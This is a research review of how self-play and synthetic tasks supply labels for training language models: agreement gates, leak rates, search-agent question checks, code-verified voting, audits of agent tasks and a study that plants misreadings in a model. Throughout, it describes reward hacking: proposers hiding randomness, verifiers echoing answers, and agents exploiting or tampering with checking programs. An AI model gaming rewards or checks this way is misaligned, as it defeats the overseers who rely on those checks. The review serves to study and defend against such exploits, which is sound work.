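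Without the gate, the two kinds of solver failed in different ways. After about 200 steps of Python training under the agreement reward, nearly all of the solver's answers agreed, but almost none were right. With a grounded solver, the proposer turned to programs whose output depends on chance or on details of the machine. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time, so the solver can't reliably predict the output, and its failures earn the proposer a reward. Wei, Sun and colleagues had described this strategy in theory, as a challenger that hides randomness in its tasks. The strategy explains why the grounded solver stopped learning, but it doesn't fully explain why the solver's accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%.

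Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim doesn't hold in the miniature language, where the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. The test there had only 150 problems, for a margin of about 8 points, so those two runs don't differ clearly from the untrained model or from the gated runs. Pu and colleagues explain that the miniature language can't produce the ambiguous outputs that a gate would otherwise have to filter out. The safer conclusion is that every question needs one predictable answer, which either a filter or the environment can guarantee.

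The first half of the claim may not extend to other tasks. The DAPO-17k mathematics problems came with known answers, so few of them should be ill-posed. Yet when He and colleagues trained a model on them with majority votes, using 16 samples per question, it collapsed within 220 steps. Pu and colleagues also used 16 samples, but their gated runs stayed stable for much longer. Their model was larger, their task was different and their questions kept changing, and any of these could have helped.

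With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run unexpectedly collapsed faster with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily, whether or not they are right. The effect may be specific to Python, since in the miniature language the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38% and the run with the ungrounded one at 18%.

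### Letting some broken programs through

Pu and colleagues then used the fully ungrounded setup and admitted each failed Python program with a fixed probability, the leak rate. A leak rate of 5% lowered accuracy only from 67.4% to 66.8%. But the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, so many more of the answers the solver agreed on were wrong. Accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.4% at 40%.

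A test that included other tasks didn't show this collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, the score on that test was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below that value only at a leak rate of 70%.

The share of invalid tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and how many of the proposer's programs fail. If half of them fail, and nothing else filters the tasks, a leak rate of 5% makes about 5% of the admitted tasks invalid. If 90% fail, the same leak rate makes 31% of them invalid, and a leak rate of 40% makes 78% invalid. A proposer that learns to write more broken programs can therefore fill much of the pool with invalid tasks even if the leak rate stays constant.

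This feedback is one reason the threshold Rad and colleagues derived doesn't predict the collapse. Pu and colleagues treat the leak rate as a false-positive rate, so a leak rate of 40% gives *J* = 0.6, well above the value at which learning should reverse. The comparison is loose because a false positive in Rad and colleagues' theory rewards a wrong answer, whereas a leak admits a question that may have no right answer. The solver's reward here also came from agreement.

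Delaying the leak didn't help. In one run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked at 5%. By step 500 the model's accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict throughout. The same leak rate from the first step had barely reduced accuracy, so the difference may partly reflect variation between runs.

Learning can stall even with a strict gate. With grounded rewards, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then rose more slowly as the solver reused old ones, and stalled at about step 440. Late in the ungrounded run with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Pu and colleagues blame the loop's difficulty filter more than the gate, and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

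### Questions with answers in documents

No program can compute who wrote a particular book, so self-play for search agents (models that answer questions by searching a document collection) needs another source of labels. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, start from the answer and work backwards:

1. Take a known answer, such as a person's name, from an existing set of training questions.
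2. Have the proposer search for facts about it and write a question that leads to it.
3. Discard the question if it is empty or very short, if it contains the answer, or if the proposer never searched.
4. Give the solver the question and every document that the proposer retrieved, without letting it search. Keep the question only if the solver reaches the known answer.
5. Let the solver attempt the remaining questions by searching, and reward each answer that matches the known one.

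The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail in step 5, so without step 4 the proposer could earn the maximum reward by writing questions that don't lead to the answer.

Step 4 shows that the documents support the answer, but not that the answer is unique. For example, Lu and colleagues describe a proposer that reads five biographies and asks who was born earliest, which is easy to answer only with those biographies. To make it harder for such questions to pass, they mix in unrelated documents from other questions, which might mention someone born even earlier.

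They tested the check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks of general questions and four of multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. The first row is calculated from their scores for each benchmark.

| Training | General questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
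| Check, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training brought almost no improvement, even though every question was still labeled with a known answer. The benefit of the unrelated documents is less certain. The multi-hop scores rise and fall as the number of documents grows, and Lu and colleagues chose four documents because that number gave the best scores on the benchmarks they then used for their main results.

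Most of the improvement also depended on training both roles. The overall average rose from 41.5 to 49.5 when both were trained, but only to 44.2 when the proposer stayed fixed. Without proposer training, the solver soon answered about 90% of the proposer's questions correctly, and its scores on two benchmarks rose and then fell.

The check rejects most of what a new proposer writes. Only 8.3% of the early questions passed when Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*. They gave the proposer a chain of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as one from Einstein through ETH Zurich, Zurich and Switzerland to Bern. More of the early questions then passed, but Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 54.9 to 55.2. The small gain makes sense if the check was already removing the bad questions,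 since a better proposer would then mainly save computation.

Giving wrong answers partial credit for mentioning the intermediate facts raised the score further, to 56.1. The signal is crude because the program only looks for exact names in the solver's reasoning, and the correlation between the names mentioned and correctness reached only 0.16.

### Questions that only appear to need several steps

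A search agent can learn very little from a question even when its answer is well supported. For example, a question might name a film, its director and the director's birthplace, then ask for the year the film was released. The question seems to need three documents, but the answer is on the film's own page. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions pseudo multi-hop.

Their proposer starts from a random document and has to build a chain of facts across several documents before it writes the question. A frozen copy of the original model then checks that the documents support the answer and removes questions it can answer without searching. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they don't start from a known answer, so the label depends on the proposer's reading of the documents and on a check by a copy of the same model.

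The proposer's reward also changes. A success rate near one half can't distinguish a hard search from a shallow one that sometimes fails, so Tan and colleagues count the number of different searches in the shortest successful attempt, *h*. If some but not all of the eight attempts succeed, the question earns

0.2 + 0.8 × min(*h*/10, 1)

If the successful attempts used 2, 7 and 9 searches, *h* is 2 and the reward is 0.36, because one attempt found a shortcut. The reward would be 0.84 for a question that always took at least 8 searches. A separate penalty applies when the model opens many documents per search. Without it, the model increasingly reopened pages it had already read.

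To test the chains, the team generated 10,000 questions in each of three ways and had another model, GLM-5, classify them.

| Proposer | Needs several documents | Only appears to | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained, must build a chain | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained, must build a chain | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

They then trained Qwen3.5-9B for 20 iterations with different parts of the method and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard search questions.

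| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| Self-play with a success-rate reward | 45.2% |
| Added fact chains | 53.3% |
| Added search-depth reward | 52.9% |
| Added both | 57.7% |
| Added both and the penalty for opening documents | 60.2% |

Half of the total gain came from plain self-play, even though most questions from the plain prompt were invalid or only appeared to need several documents. All the training runs used the same filters, which should have removed many of the invalid questions. The fact chains and the depth reward each added about 8 points, more than sampling error is likely to explain. The last 2.5 points could be chance. As the solver improved, the shortest successful attempt at a question settled at two or three searches under the success-rate reward but, as intended, stayed at eight to ten under the depth reward.

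### Votes weighted by code

Mathematics problems stated in words come with neither a program nor a document. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* keeps the majority vote for these problems but uses code to weight it. A second model, the verifier, reads the problem and one response, then writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the response's answer, that response gets several votes, usually five, instead of one.

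In the earlier example, the wrong answer 12 beat the correct answer 15 by five votes to two. Suppose each response the verifier confirms counts as five votes. If it confirms only one of the two responses with 15, that answer gets six votes and wins. If it also wrongly confirms one response with 12, that answer gets nine votes and wins again. Running code can therefore make a correct minority answer win, but only if the verifier is more reliable than the vote.

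The verifier in the main experiments gave the right verdict about 73 to 75% of the time, but fewer than four in ten of the responses it confirmed were correct. It could still help because it confirmed a larger share of the correct responses (41 to 59%) than of the wrong ones (under 27%, as these figures imply). Its errors also explain why counting only confirmed responses worked less well than giving them extra votes.

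The weighted vote beat the plain vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, often by only one or two points. The largest improvement was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%. That gain equals 1.5 of the 30 problems, though it is an average over 16 evaluations.

The verifier changed a smaller share of labels on the harder benchmarks (12.9% on MATH-500, 10.8% on AMC and 5.4% on AIME 2024), even though wrong majorities become more common as problems get harder. One likely reason is that extra votes can only promote an answer the model has already produced, and on the hardest problems it often doesn't produce the correct one.

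Running code accounts for only part of the gain. When the verifier judged responses without running code, the AIME score was 18.3%, about halfway between the plain vote and the full method. When the model verified its own responses with code, the score was 16.7%, although two other models did nearly as well verifying their own responses as with a separate verifier.

A weak verifier can give worse results than plain voting. A small Qwen model scored 14.3% on average with a verifier of half a billion parameters, compared with 15.7% with plain voting. Some of the verifier's programs did no calculation and printed the answer from the response they were supposed to test. The code ran without error and its output matched the response, so the answer was counted as confirmed.

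The approach worked best on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which translate easily into logic. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. The verifier wrote each puzzle as logical constraints, and an established solver, Z3, checked them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas plain voting lowered it to 48.6%.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

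He and colleagues tested whether a model can check its own answers when checking is much easier than solving. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, the player can combine 3, 7, 8 and 50 to reach 81 with 50 + 3 × 8 + 7. Finding this expression takes some searching, but checking it takes three small calculations.

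In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt, and that verdict became the reward. A program also computed exact scores for the expressions, which were used to measure how often the verdicts were right but not to set these rewards.

Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to produce wrong solutions that its own checks accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. Both models ended up more accurate than when trained with a reward for confidence. He et al. take the recovery as evidence that this kind of reward resists exploitation. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since random verdicts would also be right half the time, and they don't explain why accuracy recovered.

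The method also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two prompts tested. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and went from just above 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because it relies on the difference in difficulty between solving and checking. But the verdicts still come from the model, so they can share its mistakes, unlike those of a program, which could label Countdown answers perfectly with a few lines of code.

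### Valid proofs of worthless statements

A proof checker such as Lean offers the strongest guarantee that a label is correct, because a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. But it doesn't check whether the statement is worth proving. For example, there is a short, valid proof that every whole number both greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because no such number exists. A proposer could produce thousands of correctly labeled claims like this that aren't worth learning from.

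A proof checker also doesn't prevent the copying seen in *CompassPlay*'s Lean experiment. The wording penalty that reduced copying there wouldn't catch a new statement with contradictory conditions. Pu and colleagues describe another remedy, in which Bailey and colleagues add a third role to self-play to score each generated problem for relevance. A model assigns that score, so it can be wrong even when every proof is right.

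## Testing synthetic agent tasks by running models on them

A model working in a terminal, a browser or a desktop program usually changes files, web pages or settings rather than giving an answer that can be matched against a key. A checking program inspects the result and assigns the reward, so this program is the task's label. In a synthetic task, a model usually writes the checking program along with the instruction, the starting environment and a reference solution, and these parts may be inconsistent with one another.

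Suppose a task's instruction is to write a file with the total sales for each day in a log. The checking program requires columns named "date" and "total", but these names aren't in the instruction. The reference solution passes because the same model wrote both it and the checking program, using the same names in each. An agent that computes every total correctly but names the first column "day" fails. Faults like this tend to appear only when other models attempt the task.

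### The usual order of checks

Developers generally run the cheapest checks first:

1. **Static validation.** Programs confirm that the files are complete and the environment builds, and model judges compare the instruction with the checking program.
2. **Reference run.** The reference solution must earn the full reward.
3. **Attempts by a strong model.** These show whether an agent that can't see the reference solution can succeed.
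4. **Attempts by the model to be trained.** These show whether the task has a suitable difficulty.
5. **Search for exploits.** An agent tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
6. **Repair or rejection.**

The company Reflection describes most of these steps in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For terminal tasks, the reference solution must earn the full reward in five runs out of five, and a script that does nothing must earn zero in all five. Repeated runs help catch unstable checking programs, but five runs can miss some. A program that wrongly fails the reference solution 20% of the time has a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row.

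Model judges then apply more than 15 quality checks, and a strong model attempts the task. An adversarial agent with a list of known exploits also tries to get the full reward for a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection discards tasks that the strong model never solves or that the adversarial agent exploits.

*SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tries to repair failed tasks. The system generates tasks for agent skills, packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load. A failed task goes to a repair step with a diagnosis, then restarts at the first check, because any change can break something that worked before.

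### How many tasks fail

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 17,000 objective tasks for agents that search the web and write cited answers. Each task has a tree of criteria and a script that scores a response against them. About two thirds of the tasks failed before the team's search agent attempted any.

| Stage | Tasks left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17,000 | – |
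| After refining the criteria | 8,737 | 49% |
| After verifying the criteria | 6,230 | 29% |
| After removing faulty scripts | 5,934 | 5% |

Some faults are hard to catch automatically. Four graduate students examined 50 of the scripts and found that two didn't run and six had errors in the criteria, such as requirements that the task never mentioned.

A working reference solution is weak evidence that a task is sound. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) validated terminal tasks by running each task's reference solution, then had a language model audit the tasks on eight dimensions. The match between the instruction and the checking program had the largest weight, 20%. The audit accepted 5,902 tasks, classed 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847 (39%). It automatically rejected tasks with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution or overly weak checking programs.

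The team then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and repeated the audit. Rewriting would fix the sales task, since one more sentence could give the column names, but it can't fix a checking program that misses wrong totals.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repaired the environments. They generated 500 websites with working databases and counted a task as feasible if at least one sequence of actions within a length limit completed it. They also had people attempt the tasks.

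| Checks and repairs | Feasible tasks | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The fixed rules caught faults such as broken links but missed many incomplete workflows. People did worse on the rule-checked sites than on the unchecked ones. The full method combined rules with several model reviewers and repaired the faults they found. Three rounds of checking and repair raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%, and further rounds added little.

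Some filters remove tasks for being too easy or too hard, so a large reduction doesn't always mean that most tasks were faulty. Reflection cut several million tasks to nearly one million, but it was also selecting for difficulty. *ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept nearly 3,000 of more than 24,000 desktop tasks for reinforcement learning. One of its filters removed tasks that the model solved too rarely or too often, for example less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

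They also had experts review 160 of the checking programs' verdicts. Although 94.5% of the programs ran, the experts agreed with only 82.5% of the verdicts. The programs marked as failures 17 of the 117 attempts that the experts considered successful (15%), and passed 11 of the 43 that they considered unsuccessful (26%). According to the theory of Rad and colleagues, random errors at these rates (*J* ≈ 0.60) would slow learning without reversing it. But these errors may not be random, because a faulty checking program is likely to repeat its mistake every time an agent attempts the task.

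### Effects on the trained model

Tan, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on example solutions from their full system, and separately on a comparable set made without any checks or repairs. On all four benchmarks, the checked data raised the model's average score and the unchecked data lowered it. The resulting scores differed by 11.9 to 24.6 points.

Faulty tasks may account for only part of these gaps. The solutions in the unchecked set weren't checked either, so the model may have learned to imitate failed attempts. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies solutions, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

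Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model with under 10 million parameters. After training on fully checked websites, it completed 58.7% of tasks on held-out synthetic sites. When they left out the feasibility check, the share of feasible tasks fell from 94.8% to 75.6% and the model's success rate fell to 38.5%. Impossible tasks may have done so much harm because the reward includes credit for partial progress. The model could earn some reward for starting a workflow that it had no way to finish.

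Training on the audited *T1* tasks raised a 122-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. This gain reflects the whole training method, and measuring how much the audit contributed would require a matching training run on unaudited tasks.

### Does the task need the skill?

A sound task can still fail to teach what its designers intended. To test for this, Tan, Zhang and colleagues have the same agent attempt each task once with the skill files and once without, keeping everything else the same. The task passes only if the agent scores higher with the files.

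This is a sensible control, but one pair of runs is a noisy test. Suppose each run is scored only as a success or a failure. If the files make no difference, an agent that succeeds half the time will still do better with them in 25% of pairs by chance. If the files raise an agent's success rate from 30% to 60%, the task passes the test only 42% of the time. Repair adds false passes by giving failed tasks more chances. For the agent that succeeds half the time, a task with useless files has a 58% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries.

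For tasks with two or three skills, the test compares the agent's results with all the skill files and with none, so a task can pass even if only one of its skills is useful. A judge model later partly corrects for this by keeping an example solution only if every skill affected what the agent did.

The fine-tuned Qwen model learned to use skill files. On two benchmarks, training raised its scores by 8.7 to 18.9 points when it had the files and by 0.5 to 5.7 points when it didn't.

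### What solve rates of 0 and 1 can mean

A solve rate of 0 or 1 has several possible explanations, and each needs a different test. A rate of 0 can mean that the task is hard or impossible, or that the checking program rejects correct solutions. A rate of 1 can mean that the task is easy, that the agent can see the answer, or that the checking program accepts wrong solutions.

| Solve rate | Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
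|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hard | Make more attempts or use a stronger model | A genuine solution passes |
| 0 | Impossible | Run the reference solution with the agent's tools and limits | It fails |
| 0 | Wrongly checked | Submit a different solution that follows the instruction | The checking program rejects it |
| 1 | Easy | Submit deliberately wrong solutions | The checking program rejects them all |
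| 1 | Gameable | Have an agent look for exploits | A wrong solution passes |
| 1 | Answer visible | Remove the leaked material and try again | The solve rate drops |

### When every attempt fails

A handful of failures is weak evidence of how hard a task is. If a strong model solves a task 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. Even a model with a 31% success rate would fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. For 64 failures in a row, the success rate that gives the same 5% chance is about 4.6%.

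Consider 1,000 tasks with these invented success rates for the strong model:

- 700 sound tasks that it solves half the time
- 150 sound tasks that it solves 10% of the time
- 150 broken tasks that it can't solve

A rule that discards every task still unsolved after eight attempts removes all the broken tasks, about 65 of the hard ones and about 3 of the others. This improves the data but loses 43% of the hard tasks, which may be the most useful for training a capable model. With 32 attempts per task, the rule would remove only about 5 hard tasks.

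Reflection discards tasks after repeated failure as a practical filter, but acknowledges that such failure doesn't prove a task impossible. *SearchArt* (2026), a system for training search agents, uses a similar rule but gives unsolved questions to a stronger agent before discarding them.

Xie and colleagues kept unsolved tasks for reinforcement learning. Their teacher model attempted each task five times. After failures, it made extra attempts with feedback from the checking script. The model never fully solved 864 of the 5,934 objective tasks, and these became the objective part of the reinforcement-learning set.

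Faulty scripts are probably more common among these 864 tasks. In an audit of 100 tasks that the teacher had solved, only three scripts failed to match the criteria or the task, whereas the students had earlier found six out of 50. If 3% of all solved tasks and 12% of the whole set had faulty scripts, about 560 of the 864 unsolved tasks, or 65%, would have them. The samples are too small to trust this figure, and chance variation in the sample of 50 alone could lower it to about 13%. But it shows how a modest error rate across the whole set can mean a high one among the unsolved tasks.

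With partial credit, an error in one criterion affects only part of the score. Partial credit also gives failed attempts different rewards, so GRPO can learn from them. Reinforcement learning clearly improved the model's written reports but slightly lowered its scores on two benchmarks with objective answers. The team suspects that specialising in research weakened the model's general reasoning, but faulty scripts could also have contributed.

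The failed attempts can help show what went wrong. For science questions, Reflection has a model review them alongside the question and reference answer. If several attempts agree on a different answer, the reference may be wrong. If a rejected answer is defensible under another reading, the question is ambiguous. If equivalent answers get different grades, the judge is unreliable. In the sales example, eight files with the same totals but different column names would suggest that the checking program is at fault.

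A more direct test is to write a second correct solution. For software tasks, Reflection's ambiguity judge checks the tests for requirements that neither the instruction nor the visible code supports. Where practical, it then writes a program that meets the stated requirements but fails the tests. This can expose a hidden requirement even when the reference solution passes.

Reflection also removes questions that a weak model answers correctly more often than a strong one does, because their reference answers are more likely to be wrong. This can catch reference answers that contain a mistake the strong model no longer makes.

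Impossible tasks waste computation and can also teach an agent to exploit the checking program, since that is the only way to earn their reward. If one attempt in eight does so, its GRPO advantage is +2.6, and training strongly reinforces the exploit.

### When every attempt succeeds

Suppose the checking program for the sales task counts the rows in the file but never reads the totals. The reference solution passes, a script that does nothing fails, and the model may pass on every attempt, even with wrong totals. The solve rate would then make the task look easy. Changing one total in the reference solution and running the check again would reveal the fault, because the altered solution would still pass.

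Reflection uses a more thorough version of this test for software tasks. A judge first lists the requirements that follow from the instruction and the starting code, before it sees the hidden tests or the reference solution. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write incomplete programs that pass. These programs may rely only on information that the agent would have, so the judge can't use knowledge of the hidden tests to invent an exploit.

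A search for exploits can miss some, and a model may find new ones during training. Reflection therefore keeps reviewing attempts and removes tasks when new exploits appear. It also moved the checking programs for its terminal tasks into a separate environment, where they are harder for the agent to tamper with.

Solve rates between 0 and 1 need the same scrutiny. Four successes out of eight could come from a suitably difficult task, but also from an unstable checking program or an exploit that the agent finds half the time.

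### Errors that the strong model shares

Running a strong model on a task can't expose a mistake that the strong model shares with the model that generated the task. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the strong model's solution will pass a checking program built on that misreading. If the checking program is instead correct and rejects the misreading, the strong model will keep failing and the filter will discard a sound task.

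In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, 100 have wrong checking programs. The strong model makes the same mistake as 60 of these programs, so it passes those tasks, but it fails the other 40. It also fails 50 of the 900 sound tasks because of its own systematic errors. Discarding every failed task leaves 910 and lowers the share with wrong checking programs from 10% to 6.6%. But the strong model makes the same mistake as every wrong program that remains, and the 50 tasks that could have corrected its systematic errors are gone.

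Such overlap seems likely in *SKT*, where DeepSeek V4 Pro generated and repaired the tasks, made the paired runs, judged the results and served as one of four teachers. Xie and colleagues instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate the tasks, GPT-5 to write the checking scripts and Tongyi DeepResearch to attempt the tasks. Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

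Human reviewers can find errors that every model misses, but their sample should include discarded tasks. Checking only the tasks that passed can't show how many sound ones the filter discarded.

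## When the answer key shares the model's mistake

Suppose a model misreads "at most 7" as "less than 7" when it writes a program to count the values in a list that are at most 7. The program runs without error but leaves out every 7, so its output is a wrong answer key. If the same model then attempts the question, it will probably make the same mistake and match the key.

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted this misreading in a model and then trained the model by self-play with different answer keys. Because they knew the mistake in advance, they could follow it through every step of the loop.

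### Planting the misreading

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Base misread "at most" in about 12% of its answers. Fine-tuning on examples with the wrong reading raised this to 92% in a strongly planted model and 75% in a weakly planted one. The second planted mistake was counting "the *k*-th smallest" from zero, so that the "2nd smallest" value comes out as the third smallest. Both planted models made it at least 99% of the time.

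The planted model then acted as both proposer and solver:

1. The proposer writes a one-sentence specification, a program that implements it, and a call with a particular list and limit.
2. Running a program on that call gives the answer key. The runs differ in who wrote this program.
3. The solver, given only the specification and the call, answers eight times.
4. The loop keeps the task if between one and seven of the eight answers match the key.
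5. The model trains on up to two matching solutions to each task.

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning on successful attempts, not GRPO. Each round began with 3,000 requests for tasks, about 15% of them on "at most".

Take the list 3, 7, 5, 9, 7 and the limit 7. The correct count is 4, and the misreading gives 2. To correct the misreading directly, a task has to pass three gates:

- **Generation.** The proposer must write a task on which the two readings give different answers. The limit 7 does this. With the limit 8, both readings give 4, so the task can't expose the mistake.
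- **Key.** The key must be 4. A key of 2 rewards the misreading.
- **Pass band.** At least one of the solver's eight answers must be 4, and at least one must be something else.

### Keys from two different programs

In one set of runs, the answer key came from running the proposer's program. In another, the model from before the planting wrote a new program from the same specification, and the loop ran that program on the same call. Control runs used the first kind of key but included no training tasks about either misreading. The table gives the share of correct answers on 100 test questions whose list contains the limit.

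| Run | Before training | Control, round 3 | Own program, round 3 | Original model's program, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 3% | 2% | 0% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second run | 3% | 2% | 1% | 28% |
| Weak planting, first run | 5% | 4% | 2% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second run | 5% | 4% | 3% | 29% |

Chauhan and colleagues checked 1,302 "at most" tasks from three rounds, and the proposer's own program gave the misread count on every one. They acknowledge that this result was nearly guaranteed, because the planting data included programs with the mistake. The improvement under the other key is more informative. It appeared in all four runs, although two runs from the same planted model ended 30 points apart. The better one continued for six rounds and reached 88%.

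The original model was an unusually good choice to write the answer key, because the researchers knew it didn't have the planted mistake. They therefore treat these results as an upper limit on what a second program can do. Even the original model counted from zero on its own in 5 to 8% of the "*k*-th smallest" tasks in the strong runs and 26 to 34% in the weak ones.

In the weak control runs, the frequency of the misreading fell from 75% to 61% and 71%, but the model gave other wrong answers instead, so tracking only the misreading would have given a false impression of progress.

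### Mistakes about Python

In these runs, the solver was given a program and predicted its output. Running the programs corrected mistakes that the original model already made about Python. Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so `round(54.5)` gives 54. The model rounded such numbers away from zero in 61% of its answers and mishandled division with negative numbers in 41%.

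| Key, after three rounds | Rounding mistake (two runs) | Division mistake (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the program | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Output the proposer predicted, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| Control, no tasks that expose either mistake | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

Running the program exposes a mistake about how Python rounds numbers, because the interpreter applies the actual rule. But it can't show that the model misread the specification, because the interpreter is given only the program.

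The proposer wrote fewer tasks that exposed mistakes as training went on. In one run with execution keys, the number that exposed the rounding mistake fell from 60 to 20 by the third round, and the number for the division mistake fell from 128 to 24. The rate of a third mistake, the idea that Python can convert the text "3.0" directly to an integer, rose in all the Python runs, from 14% to between 19% and 38%.

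### When the correct answer almost never appears

The original model's answer key was right on most "*k*-th smallest" tasks, but it barely helped. After six rounds with this key, the strongly planted model still counted from zero 96% of the time.

The pass band explains why. If each answer is correct with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that a task with a correct key passes is

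1 − (1 − *q*)⁸ − *q*⁸

If *q* is one in a thousand, this is 0.8%, or about three tasks out of 400. The first round of the strong runs had about 400 correctly keyed tasks of this kind, and the band kept one task in one run and four in the other. GRPO would have the same problem.

For "at most", the strongly planted model gave the correct answer 3% of the time on the test questions. If those answers had been spread evenly, about 22% of the correctly keyed tasks would have passed. In the first round of the most successful run, only 9 out of roughly 380 did. Probably the correct answers cluster on a few questions, or the model gives them less often on the generated tasks than on the test.

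Once some correct answers appear, they can lead to more. In that run, the band kept 9, 38, 76 and then 114 "at most" tasks in successive rounds. But the early count predicts improvement poorly. This run started with the fewest such tasks and improved the most, while runs that started with 17 to 31 ended round 3 at 23 to 29% correct.

The zero-counting mistake became less frequent in only one run. Its frequency fell to 90% after the loop had trained on just eight "*k*-th smallest" tasks, two of them with wrong keys, and then to 61%. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes similar jumps in reinforcement learning, in which a model fails a hard question for many steps and then abruptly solves it. Before such a jump, the model's failed responses have a distinctive pattern of uncertainty near the beginning, which might help developers find questions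 the model is close to solving.

More samples would help a little. If one answer in a thousand is correct, 64 attempts have a 6% chance of including at least one correct answer. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adding hints during training so that correct attempts appear more often, without changing the reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that their model initially never solved. Rewards for partial progress and for variety didn't help, but adding easier examples eventually let the model solve the original task. Nobody has tried these remedies on the planted misreadings.

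### Overcounting after the correction

The corrected model got worse at some questions. With the list 3, 7, 5, 9, 7 and the limit 8, the answer is 4 under either reading. After training, the model more often counted the 9 and answered 5. One response listed "4, 5, 9, 6, 13, 9, and 17" as the prices that are at most 16.

Chauhan and colleagues could see this because their test included 50 neighbours, which are questions close to the mistake where the old misreading still gives the right answer. In the longest run, answers that were too high rose from 7% to 46% of all answers to these questions. The model's most likely answer was right on 37 of the 50 before training and on 23 after six rounds. If the test had included only lists that contain the limit, it would have shown only the rise to 88%.

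All four runs with the original model's key showed the effect, and none of the others did. It was strongest when the next value in the list was one above the limit, and it never occurred when no value was above the limit. The researchers offer three explanations but can't distinguish between them with their data.

The training tasks may have been too one-sided, since only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks had a limit that wasn't in the list. On the rest, the model could get the right answer by counting the values up to and including the nearest one at or above the limit. This rule correctly gives 4 when the limit is 7, but wrongly gives 5 when it is 8.

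The model may also have learned from faulty reasoning, because the loop selected solutions by their final answer alone. A solution that counts 3, 5, 7 and 9 but leaves out the second 7 also reaches 4. Of 840 training solutions that a script could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still matched the key. Another possible cause is that the planted examples, which always included the limit in the list, taught the model to expect it there.

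The Python corrections had similar but less consistent side effects. The remainder of −90 divided by 9 is 0, but after training with execution keys, the model gave the divisor as the remainder in 29 to 38% of its attempts at such questions, compared with 10% before. In the tasks that corrected the division mistake, the right remainder was always the old wrong answer plus the divisor, and the model seems to have extended this pattern to exact divisions. However, the error also became somewhat more common in one control run without those tasks.

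### Asking for the missing cases

If one-sided tasks cause the overcounting, adding neighbours should reduce it. In two further runs, Chauhan and colleagues used half of the "at most" requests to ask for lists that don't contain the limit. Among 2,061 tasks whose inputs they could check, the planted proposer wrote none with such a list.

It often changed the specification instead. In some tasks, it assumed that no value equalled the limit but then supplied a list that contained the limit, which made the question ill-posed. In others, it redefined the count with a clause such as "the cap value itself does not count", which makes 2 the correct answer for 3, 7, 5, 9, 7 and a limit of 7.

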